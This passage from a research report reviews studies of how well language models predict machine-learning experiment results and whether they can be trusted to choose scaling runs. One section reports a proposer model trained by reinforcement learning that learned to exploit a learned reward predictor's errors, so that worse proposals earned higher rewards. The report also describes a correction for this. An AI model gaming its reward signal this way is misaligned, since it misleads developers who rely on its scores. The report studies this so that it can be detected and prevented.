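| Forecasts registered before a public run ends | No model can know the result | Weeks or months of waiting | Few questions, and rarely a rejected alternative |

Private logs work better for a lab testing another developer's model than for a lab testing its own. However, the lab then has to send confidential results to the other developer or run that developer's model on its own machines.

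Newly trained runs are the best choice for most outside evaluators. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 runs of a model with 124 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a set like that would take under 100 hours on one H100. Some of the changes they tested took effect only after the part of the run shown to the models, so the early curve couldn't reveal the answer. Training 175 new recipes, the number suggested by the memorization example, once each at 600 million parameters would take about 5,300 H100 hours. A well-funded group could afford that, but the target scale is still far below the frontier.

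New experiments take much more effort when people have to carry them out. Wen and colleagues obtained 33 unpublished pairs of ideas from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103.4 hours carrying out each one. With so few pairs, the standard error is more than 8 points.

Registered forecasts reach the largest public scales, but they are too rare to do more than check results from the other two.

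New answers are useful only while they remain secret. Publishing them lets others verify the scoring, but the next generation of models may train on them. An evaluator can instead publish a hash of the answer file before the first test, reuse the questions while they stay private, and release the answers when the test is retired.

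## How well current models predict training outcomes

Current language models predict the results of machine learning experiments much better than chance, and better still when they can read records of similar experiments. The evidence comes from seven studies, which differ mainly in the information they give the predictor. Five provide only a description of an idea or its code, one adds the results of past experiments, and one provides the first part of the run itself. The studies offer less evidence about scaling decisions, because the result to be predicted is almost always at the same scale as the information provided.

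### From a description or a code change

Wen and colleagues built their test from pairs of ideas in conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to ignore its safety rules). The model reads a summary of each idea that omits the results and predicts which one won on most of the paper's benchmarks. The test set has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model tested. GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right, even with a search tool that found and summarized earlier papers. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well.

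Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the correct answers alone for 6,000 older pairs raised its accuracy to 77.0%. When Wen and colleagues instead trained it on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to correct answers, it scored 48%. Training on the answers raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so GPT-4.1's larger gain probably depended on what it already knew about recent research.

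Human specialists also found the task hard. For 45 pairs about language models, five specialists each made a prediction, and their majority vote was right on 22, compared with 29 for the trained system. Counting only the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the results were known, gives 27. With so few pairs, each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. On the 33 unpublished pairs described earlier, the trained system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

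Mule and colleagues took their 11,488 pairs of ideas from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a site that recorded the best results on each benchmark, and kept 869 pairs for testing. A model got a pair right only if it picked the correct idea when shown the two in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored between 20% and 25% before training and 77.1% after it. Llama 3.1 8B started higher, at 30.0%, but reached only 56.5%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training.

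The trained model's advantage over GPT-5 disappeared in other fields. On 705 pairs from leaderboards outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. One possible reason is that the model had partly learned to pick the newer method. That would often be right, since leaderboard scores rise over time, but it would help less on these pairs, which cover only papers from 2024 onward. Mule and colleagues found a strong bias toward newer ideas in most of their trained models, though only on the easiest pairs.

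Some of what the models learned carried over to the test set from Wen and colleagues, where a version of Qwen3-8B that Mule and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning scored 67.5%, well above GPT-4.1's score without training. However, its written reasons were often reduced to superficial remarks, such as that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

Two further studies test how well models predict the results of complete programs. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, the best model picked the better of two programs 61.5% of the time. Running both programs and comparing their validation scores identified the winner on the final test only 72.2% of the time. The model found the best of five programs in 31.1% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

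In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to predict everything a program would print, including errors and scores. Its predicted validation score was within 5% of the real one for 78.1% of new programs, compared with 55.6% for copying the score of the most similar program in its training data. However, the new programs came from tasks the model had trained on. Predicting a score to within 5% also may not be enough to choose between two good programs. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), which trains a model to pick the better program directly, reports that predictions of program output identify the better of two programs only about 60% of the time.

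*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models on predicting the size of an effect as well as its direction. It covers eight Kaggle tasks, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working programs, of which 269 gave usable results. Each run could take at most 15 minutes. For half of the proposals, the models were told to suggest a plausible change that would make the score worse, so that the set would include enough failures.

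Five models then predicted the new score from the current program, its score, the idea and the code change. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task. The table gives R², the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, and the slope of a line fitted to predicted changes as a function of actual changes. The last column divides R² by the slope to give the average actual change per unit of predicted change.

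| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction | Actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

An R² of 0.49 is a correlation of 0.70. If predictions and outcomes follow a normal distribution, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest will on average beat the average idea by 70% as much as the best idea would.

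Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the score change for 82% of the ideas, compared with about 57% for always predicting a worse score. The models that proposed the ideas were trying either to help or to harm the score, and the result matched their aim about 74% of the time. Opus 5.5's margin over this second baseline is modest.

A developer sees the prediction before the result, and the last column of the table shows that the predictions are too large on average. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of one standard deviation, the developer should expect about 0.8. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large effects, since Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2 when a change improved the score by two standard deviations. But any forecaster with incomplete information underestimates the largest changes, because luck and unknown details helped to make them large.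 A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope (the predicted change per unit of actual change) of 0.49, and Opus 5.5's slope is higher.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. In one of the dog breed runs, GPT-6 Astra proposed much stronger regularization (a penalty on large parameter values) to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00. Each idea ran only once, so some of these misses may be noise, and nobody knows what R² a perfect forecaster could reach. Results depended little on which model wrote the code. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 58 ideas.

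### Why the chance-level result is out of date

Wen and colleagues concluded that models without special training did no better than random guessing. This conclusion doesn't hold for current models, and it may have understated how well models could predict outcomes in 2025.

GPT-4.1 was tested with the same strict scoring that Mule and colleagues used, in which each question is asked in both orders and the model must be right both times. A model that guesses scores 50% only if it makes the same guess both times. GPT-4.1's overall score was 51.9%. If it was consistent on 80% of the pairs, for example, it was right on 65% of those, so its answers could have contained useful information that the scoring hid.

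Newer models do better without training. GPT-5 got its 61.1% under this strict scoring. Bansal and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they ran the experiments themselves and the outcomes couldn't have been in any model's training data. Current models also seem to use extra reasoning better. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but made little difference for the two weakest models.

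We can't say exactly how much models have improved, because these studies use different questions. Running a current model on the pairs from Wen and colleagues wouldn't give a reliable answer, since the papers are probably in its training data by now. The questions from Bansal and colleagues may also be easier, because people have written a great deal about Kaggle competitions and many of the changes are familiar, such as adding a feature or adjusting regularization. A model has less relevant information to draw on when it judges a new research method.

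### From past experiments

A developer choosing what to scale up usually has a log of earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such a log helps. Its 2,653 records come from nine research environments and took 171,862 H100 hours to produce. Six of the environments involve pretraining small language models, two involve later training, and one involves speeding up a finished model.

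Each environment has a reference recipe. Each record describes one change to that recipe, such as a new learning rate or a different architecture, and the gain it produced. For pretraining, the gain is the reduction in bits per byte on ten groups of benchmark questions. The predictor, Claude Opus 5, reads the reference recipe and a proposed change, then estimates the gain. In some conditions, its prompt also includes past records. When these come from the same environment, there are between 34 and 536 of them.

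The table gives average rank correlations between predicted and actual gains. The two mechanical baselines use the same records as the model. Nearest neighbors predicts the median gain of the most similar past changes, and ridge regression fits a linear formula to features of each change.

| Where the records come from | Opus 5, no records | Opus 5, with records | Nearest neighbors | Ridge regression |
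|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same environment (five tested) | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Other environments (five tested) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Records from the same environment helped in all five cases. Predicting from nearest neighbors alone reached 0.78 in the largest pretraining test, so some of the test changes must closely resemble recorded ones. Opus 5 reached 0.90 in that test, so it was doing more than copying the closest match.

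Predicting outcomes in one environment using records from others is a harder test of understanding. Wang and colleagues gave the model 244 records from four pretraining environments and asked it about 71 changes in a fifth, after removing those changes and their near-duplicates from the records. The correlation rose in all five environments, but in two the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero.

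One example shows why the mechanical baselines failed at this. The change was a variant of Muon, an optimizer (the rule that updates a model's parameters during training), tested in an environment based on Nanochat, a small open training project. Nearest neighbors predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte because similar changes had mostly improved results in the other environments. But Nanochat's reference recipe already used Muon, so the variant had no older optimizer to replace, and it made the model worse by 0.036. Opus 5 without any records predicted that the change would make the model worse by 0.035, presumably because it took account of what the recipe already contained.

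This is one example, and Opus 5 won't usually be so accurate, but the same problem affects any log that covers more than one recipe. A record that "Muon helped" is useful only if it also includes what Muon replaced. Across all the Nanochat test changes, nearest neighbors had a correlation of −0.17, so following that method's ranking would have been slightly worse than choosing at random.

Wang and colleagues also had the predictor, Opus 5, choose three of 16 candidate changes and measured its regret. Choosing at random gave a regret of 0.0111 bits per byte. Opus 5 averaged 0.0025 without any records, and records from other environments cut that by 52%, to 0.0012. This reduction of 0.0013 is small compared with chance variation. Repeated runs of the reference recipes with different seeds had standard deviations between 0.0034 and 0.0057, so another run could easily change which candidate counts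 as the best.

The benefit of starting with past records lasted over several rounds of choices. In five simulated research projects, each predictor made 24 selections over eight rounds and saw each round's results before the next. Starting with records from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8% on average, and starting with records from other environments raised it by 11.6%. Scoring 16 candidates cost about $6.30, compared with about $127 for a typical single experiment.

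Records improved predictions more than extra reasoning did. In one pretraining environment, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. Records also mattered more than the choice of model. Among 13 models, the weakest with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Extra reasoning can still be worthwhile when no records exist, since the improvement in R² that Bansal and colleagues found for Opus 5.5 is equivalent to a correlation rising from 0.59 to 0.70.

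### From the start of a training curve

In their benchmark, TEA LEAVES, Zhao and colleagues give the predictor the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the settings, a description and parts of the training code. The predictor then forecasts eight later points on the curve, the last of them at the end of the run. The benchmark includes 150 runs each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 runs that individual users uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

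The skill score compares each forecast with simply repeating the last observed value. For each run r,

ratio(r) = (mean absolute error of the forecast)/(mean absolute error of repeating the last value)

and the skill is

S = 1 − geometric mean of the ratios

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one that repeats the last value scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. Zhao and colleagues take the geometric mean within each source of runs and then across sources, so that a large source doesn't dominate.

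Suppose a forecaster has an error of 0.05 on one run and 0.30 on another, and repeating the last value has an error of 0.20 on both. The ratios of the forecaster's error to that baseline are 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is 0.61, so the skill is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. The skill formula given earlier for loss forecasts averages the errors before dividing, which would give 1 − 0.175/0.20 = 0.125. Both formulas are valid, but their scores can't be compared with each other.

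| Runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning loss | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Hugging Face users' runs | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The best curve fitter on loss is LC-PFN, a small network trained on artificial learning curves that takes only the numbers as input. The language models' lead over it is small. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead comes entirely from fine-tuning runs, where it is ahead by 0.10. On pretraining alone, its lead is zero, and Opus 5's is 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.11. An evaluator who wants to forecast a smooth pretraining curve therefore gains little from a language model once a fifth of the run is visible. The lead is larger when a tenth of the run is visible, because the two models still have a skill of 0.51 to 0.54 while LC-PFN falls to 0.18.

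Rewards in reinforcement learning are noisier, so the curve alone is less informative. About a third of Opus 5's lead on these runs came from reading about the experiment. All methods did much worse on the Hugging Face users' runs, mainly because those logs contain few measurements. When Zhao and colleagues removed measurements from the better logs to match and added similar noise, they reproduced almost all of the extra difficulty.

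#### Related runs and extra tools

Related runs helped a lot, as the records did in Wang and colleagues. Adding the complete curves of three similar runs to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%. Adding three random runs cut it by only 3%, which is within the margin of error. The database also has to be large enough to contain a close match. Zhao and colleagues got the full benefit with 1,726 past runs to search, but with 17 the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

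Tools made less difference. Running the models as agents, with Python and optional web search, cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and never changed skill by more than 0.11. Only Opus 5 clearly improved, and only on fine-tuning runs.

A mechanical baseline can use past runs as well as a language model can. Given the same three related runs, another curve-fitting network had a skill of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 129 newer runs, both language models scored 0.74, while a standard method that averages many decision trees scored 0.76 after being trained on past runs. Fits to the visible curve are therefore too weak to be the only baseline for a language model.

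#### Choosing between runs

Zhao and colleagues tested choices between runs using the 72 small runs they had trained themselves. In half of these, a code change froze the embeddings, the part of the model that represents each token as a list of numbers, from step 150 onward. The freeze began after the part of the loss curve that the predicting models could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098 nat, and the actual increase was 0.116 nat.

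The 36 correct answers are less impressive than they sound because every pair tests the same change, freezing the embeddings early, repeated with three learning rates, two schedules and six seeds. A model that predicts that this change is harmful gets every pair right. The effect is also about 19 times the standard deviation between seeds (0.006 nat), so random variation between seeds is very unlikely to reverse it. The result does show that the models could predict the effect of this change on a run they hadn't seen. Opus 5 was right on 73% of 33 pairs with a subtler difference, the length of the final phase in which the learning rate falls.

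A second test replayed ten sweeps of pretraining runs, where each sweep varied settings such as the learning rate. The predictor saw the first 20% of every run and chose which runs to continue. In a sweep of eight runs, for example, continuing only one takes 0.20 + 0.80/8 = 30% of the compute needed to finish all eight. When GPT-5.6 Sol picked one run to continue, its final result was on average within 1% of the best, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst runs. Simply continuing the runs that were ahead at the 20% mark gave equally good results only if a quarter to a half of all runs were continued, so using the forecasts took 34% to 43% less compute than this rule. The forecasts gave no advantage on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning sweeps.

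Models can be better at matching settings to outcomes than their forecasts suggest. When shown two finished curves and two sets of settings, the strongest models matched them correctly 82% to 86% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues had the models forecast a curve for each set of settings and used those forecasts to match the runs, accuracy was close to chance. Evaluators who want to test how well a model chooses between configurations should therefore ask it to choose directly, as well as asking for numerical forecasts.

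#### Runs that fail

No method reliably predicted that a run would fail. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 rated the run that would fail as riskier than a healthy one about 73% of the time. This fell to between 61% and 67% when the failure was 10% away.

Those rates are too low for a useful alarm. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general method, a set of decision trees rather than a language model, caught 41% of failures. If one run in ten fails, a developer who stopped every run that set off the alarm would lose 18 healthy runs out of 100 to catch about four failing ones. The loss or reward curve may contain too little warning. Gradients or the model's own outputs might provide more, but the predictors weren't given them.

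### How close these tests come to a scaling decision

Deciding which training configuration to scale up requires comparing configurations and predicting, from smaller runs, how they will perform at a larger scale. Most of the seven studies test comparisons between configurations, but none clearly tests both comparison and prediction at a larger scale.

Wang and colleagues come closest, in one of their five tests with records from other environments. The target model had 190 million parameters, less than twice as many as the models in the records, which had 100 to 153 million. In the invented choice between filtered and broad text, the target was 64 times the size of the proxy runs. The rank correlation in Wang and colleagues' test was 0.78 with the records and 0.72 without them, with a 95% interval for the improvement from −0.07 to 0.18. The average error was slightly higher with the records.

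Two projects described earlier involve predicting the results of larger runs, but *SLDBench v2* doesn't score choices, and NCPL is a specialized predictor, not a general AI system.

| Study | What the predictor sees | Does it compare configurations? | Is the answer at a larger scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Summaries of two ideas | Yes | No |
| Mule and colleagues | Summaries of two ideas | Yes | No |
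| *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* | Two programs and a report on the data | Yes | No |
| Ko and colleagues | One program and a summary of the data | Only through predicted outputs | No |
| Bansal and colleagues | A working program and a proposed change | Yes, before and after the change | No |
| Wang and colleagues | A proposed change, with or without past records | Yes | In one test, by less than a factor of two |
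| Zhao and colleagues | The first 20% of a run and its settings | In two smaller tests | No, later in the same run |

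## Whether a good score means good scaling decisions

Suppose an AI system ranks 88% of the pairs correctly in a new archive that it can't have seen, where picking the small-scale leader gets 80%. That is a good score, but a developer who wants the system to choose the next large run has to accept four more claims:

- The archive resembles frontier training closely enough for the skill to carry over.
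- The questions resemble the decisions that researchers face.
- A system that predicts results well also chooses well.
- The skill survives when the system proposes the candidates itself.

The developer needs all four claims to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. If each claim has a 75% chance of being true given that the ones above it are, the chance that all four are true is about 32%.

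### Old runs and new methods

The largest run in any controlled archive is about 1,000 times smaller than a frontier run, and frontier training has been changing fast. Pachocki (2026) reports in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, calculated the sevenfold speed-up mentioned earlier by fitting two straight lines to the published losses. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

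Someone who extended the old line nine months past the break would have predicted a fall of 0.017, but the actual fall was 0.117. That error of 0.10 is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

A scaling law might have done better because it predicts from compute instead of dates. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much compute each model used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would also like to see the losses plotted against training FLOPs. An old scaling law could still fit the new models if they simply used far more compute, but if they used better recipes, the law's constants have changed.

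Probably both happened. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues on LessWrong that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the break is partly a one-off. It may also look sharper than it was. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which would have hidden some of the earlier progress.

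A change of recipe hurts forecasts more than it hurts rankings. In the invented choice between filtered educational text and broader web text, suppose a new optimizer cuts the loss above the floor by 20% for both recipes. At 9.6 billion parameters, the filtered recipe then reaches 2.480 instead of 2.525, and the broad one reaches 2.456 instead of 2.505. A predictor that relied on the old curves would be wrong by 0.045 and 0.049, more than twice the gap it predicted between the recipes, but it would still pick the right one. There is a hint of this in Wang and colleagues' test with a 190-million-parameter target, where records from other environments slightly raised both the rank correlation and the average error.

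Rankings can still change, though. In the same example, the new optimizer lowers the curves' crossing point from 1.2 billion parameters to about 600 million, so the better recipe for a 900-million-parameter target changes from the filtered one to the broad one.

The example also assumes the new method helps equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods help little in small runs, or even hurt, and help more as compute grows. In Davidson's made-up figures, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a standard one at 10^20 FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. DataDecide's largest runs used less than 10^21 FLOPs. A predictor trained on runs of that size would learn that such a design gives little benefit.

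Davidson wants AI companies to publish how well each year's new algorithms perform when trained with the previous year's compute. These results would also help evaluators, because they would show how the same recipe performs at two large scales. Until then, an evaluator can split an archive by date, train the predictor only on runs from before a change of method, and test it on later ones. The evaluator should score forecasts and rankings separately, since the predictor may still rank configurations correctly when its forecasts are wrong. Pachocki thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, so evaluators will need to repeat the test.

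### Whether the questions are the right ones

Most of the archives contain only pretraining runs, but developers also make large bets on later training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's record that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. A test built on pretraining archives would have missed most of the decisions behind that progress.

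Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports that when the pretraining loss of open-weight reasoning models stayed fixed, their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to closed labs. Still, a good score on pretraining questions is a reason to trust a system with pretraining choices, but little evidence that it can make other training choices well.

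Retrospective questions are also better defined than real decisions, because the evaluator has already decided what counts as success. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks in TasteVal, where a model designs experiments and a coding agent carries them out. Claude Opus 5.0's compute efficiency relative to experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts could see the scoring method when they did the tasks, and with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. But both models lost more than half their efficiency, so their performance may depend a good deal on having a clear target.

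The sample ranking question given earlier also gives the system the standard deviation of scores between seeds. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single gain smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It could answer the sample question well and still mistake random variation for a real gain in its own work, where it would have to measure the variation itself.

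### Whether good predictors choose well

Prediction and choice are closely linked when a developer is making a final choice among fixed candidates, because the developer just picks the configuration with the best predicted result. They are less closely linked when a researcher is deciding which small experiments to run, because the researcher learns little from an experiment whose result is easy to predict.

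Kanke tested both skills on the same experiments in rTaste. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and, working alone or as a team of agents, proposed five small experiments for each paper. They set a threshold for each experiment, gave the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked each set of five from most to least worthwhile. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked, with at most 45 minutes on one GPU for each. Three models judged the results.

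The forecasts had some skill. Their average Brier score was 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for always giving the pass rate from the other papers. Some of that advantage may come from knowing how strict the thresholds were, since GPT-6 Astra's experiments passed 20% of the time and Fable 5.1's passed 55%. A forecaster who knew only each model's own pass rate would have scored about 0.218, achieving nearly half of the improvement.

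The agents' rankings were less impressive. Their top-ranked experiment was the judges' favorite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking whichever experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. The top-ranked experiment did better than that rule by 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15).

Agents tended to write down their most obvious experiments first and rank them in roughly that order. They also favored experiments likely to pass, since 47% of first choices passed, compared with 29% of last choices. So they may have used their skill at prediction to pick safe experiments. However, the agents knew that all five experiments would run, and they might have ranked more carefully if the ranking had decided which ones ran. The judges also saw the results and tended to prefer experiments that had passed, which may have made the first choices look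 better than they were.

The buying tests in *SLDBench v2* give a similar reason for caution, since systems' ranking when they received all the data was a poor predictor of their ranking when they had to buy it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can plan small experiments should therefore test that directly. A ranking score is much better evidence of whether a system can do the last step, choosing which candidate to scale up, than of whether it can plan experiments.

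### When the system proposes the candidates

In a retrospective task, the evaluator supplies the candidates. A system that also generates the candidates will tend to pick ones it overrates. Suppose that real gains average zero with a standard deviation of one unit, and that the system's prediction errors are just as variable. Of eight proposals, the one with the highest predicted gain will then have an average predicted gain of 2.0 units and an average real gain of 1.0. This is still better than picking at random, but the overestimate grows if the proposer learns what the predictor overrates.

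Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to small language models. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every proposal, and they estimated that running 25,600 proposals would take 1.15 million GPU hours and cost more than $16 million. So they had GPT-6 Sol read records of finished experiments and predict each proposal's gain, as in the earlier work on research world models, and rewarded Qwen3.8-27B for high predicted gains.

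In one version, the predictor kept the same 100 records throughout. To check it, Lin and colleagues ran four of the proposer's suggestions for each held-out research situation. The predictor ranked 72% of pairs correctly after 16 training steps but only 37% after 128, which is worse than guessing. Over the same period, the correlation between predicted and real differences among proposals fell from 0.69 to −0.42, so by then worse proposals tended to earn higher rewards.

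For example, the predictor forecast that one optimizer change would produce a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on a standardized scale in an environment based on Nanochat, but the actual result was −1.46. Because the proposer earned rewards for suggesting this change, the change's share of Nanochat proposals rose from 30% to 79% by step 64.

LM2LM, the method Lin and colleagues recommend, pauses training a few times to run some of the proposals that the predictor currently rates highest, then adds the results to its records. With this correction, pairwise accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%, and the other measure stayed between 0.50 and 0.71. The share of Nanochat proposals with the bad optimizer change fell to 8%.

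The results depended on which proposals were run. The table compares three ways of allocating 200 real experiments, by the average gain of the trained model's proposals on ordinary language models, which predict the next token.

| The predictor's records | Average gain (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 100 initial records and 100 top-rated current proposals | 0.0171 |
| 100 initial records and 100 more picked at random | 0.0148 |
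| 100 initial records and 100 current proposals picked at random | 0.0108 |

Running the top-rated proposals works best because training is about to reinforce them, so mistakes about them do the most harm.

This is a harsh test, since reinforcement learning rewards a system for exploiting the predictor's mistakes. A system that only suggests ten recipes and ranks them would have a milder version of the problem. But a lab could easily train its agents against such a predictor, and an evaluation done before that training would have shown the 72% but not the 37%.

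An evaluator can check for this by asking the system to propose its own candidate configurations, then training both its top-rated ones and a random sample. A developer who relied on the system would get the accuracy measured on the top-rated ones. Fifty extra runs of 150 million parameters would take about 100 H100 hours. The evaluator should repeat the check whenever the system is trained further.

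The results also offer some hope that proposers can transfer to new model families. Lin and colleagues trained one proposer without any records from the Qwen3 family, then tested it on that family. Its proposals gained 0.054 bits per byte on average, compared with 0.022 for GPT-6 Sol when it was given records from other families. However, the main version's proposals still made ordinary language models worse 39% of the time, and none of these experiments tested whether a gain in a small model would hold in a much larger one.

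### What live experiments can add

Several of these doubts don't apply to TasteVal, because the model designs its own experiments, which are then run. TasteVal has eight tasks, including selecting pretraining data, pretraining language models and fine-tuning. Each model tested gets 40 hours on one H100, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who had the same budget and coding agent.

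For each task, the compute multiplier is the compute the best expert needed to reach a target score, divided by the compute the model needed. The target is the final score of whichever did worse. The multiplier averaged 2.30 for Opus 5.5, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because the results vary so much from task to task.

These tasks don't require committing to a large training run. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the real tasks secret but published one that they didn't use. In it, an AI system has to pick the best 500 million tokens, from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, for training a model with 33.5 million parameters. That training run needs about 10^17 FLOPs, or four minutes on an H100 at 40% of peak speed. Even if it took several times longer in practice, the system could do the full-size run dozens of times within its budget. It would never have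 to predict a large run's result from a small one, which is what makes scaling decisions difficult.

TasteVal also provides little evidence about unfamiliar configurations. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the final submissions, and it labeled none as having a component new to the literature.

#### Checking one kind of score against the other

Live tests take a lot of compute to repeat, so evaluators would like to know whether retrospective scores predict live ones. A study could give 20 systems both kinds of test. In the live test, each system would make 20 decisions. For each one, it would get a small compute budget for its own experiments, choose one of five new recipes to scale up, and be scored by its regret. The evaluator would train every recipe at the target scale once and reuse the results for all 20 systems. At 600 million parameters, the 100 large runs would take about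 3,000 H100 hours. If each system could use up to a tenth of a large run's compute on each decision, the small experiments would add up to about 1,200 more hours.

The main trap is general capability. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index explains 95% of the variation in its compute multiplier, when they fit separate lines for older and newer models. Almost any test on which stronger models do better would therefore look like a good predictor of live performance. Suppose the retrospective and live scores have a correlation of 0.90, and general capability has a correlation of 0.92 with the retrospective score and 0.97 with the live one. The correlation that remains after accounting for general capability is

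(0.90 − 0.92 × 0.97)/√((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.97²)) = 0.08

In that case, a developer would learn almost nothing from the retrospective test that they couldn't learn from a general benchmark. With 20 systems, the study also couldn't measure the remaining correlation precisely. An estimate of 0.50 would have a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.78.

Comparing each system with itself avoids this problem. The evaluator can check whether a system that predicts data decisions better than optimizer decisions, relative to other systems, also chooses better when the live decision is about data. A randomized experiment would provide stronger evidence. The evaluator could give agents a good predictor's forecasts in a randomly chosen half of their live attempts and see whether their regret is lower in those attempts.

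Jaffe and Sherburn have already collected some of the data for a first attempt by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs. They estimate that models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that chance variation allows. Several of the same models have compute multipliers, so anyone with both sets of figures could compare them, though both improve with release date, which could by itself make them correlate.

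They also made one version of Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and it was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the standard version (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18). But it also searched the literature much more widely, so the predictions may not explain the difference.

### Human baselines

A developer deciding whether to delegate a choice to an AI system needs to know how well its current staff make that choice. If a system scores three points higher than the rule of picking the small-scale leader, it would be worth using if experienced researchers beat that rule by one point, but not if they beat it by ten. Human scores are mostly missing for scaling questions. Wen and colleagues tested specialists on comparing research ideas, with no change of scale, and Kanke had no human baseline.

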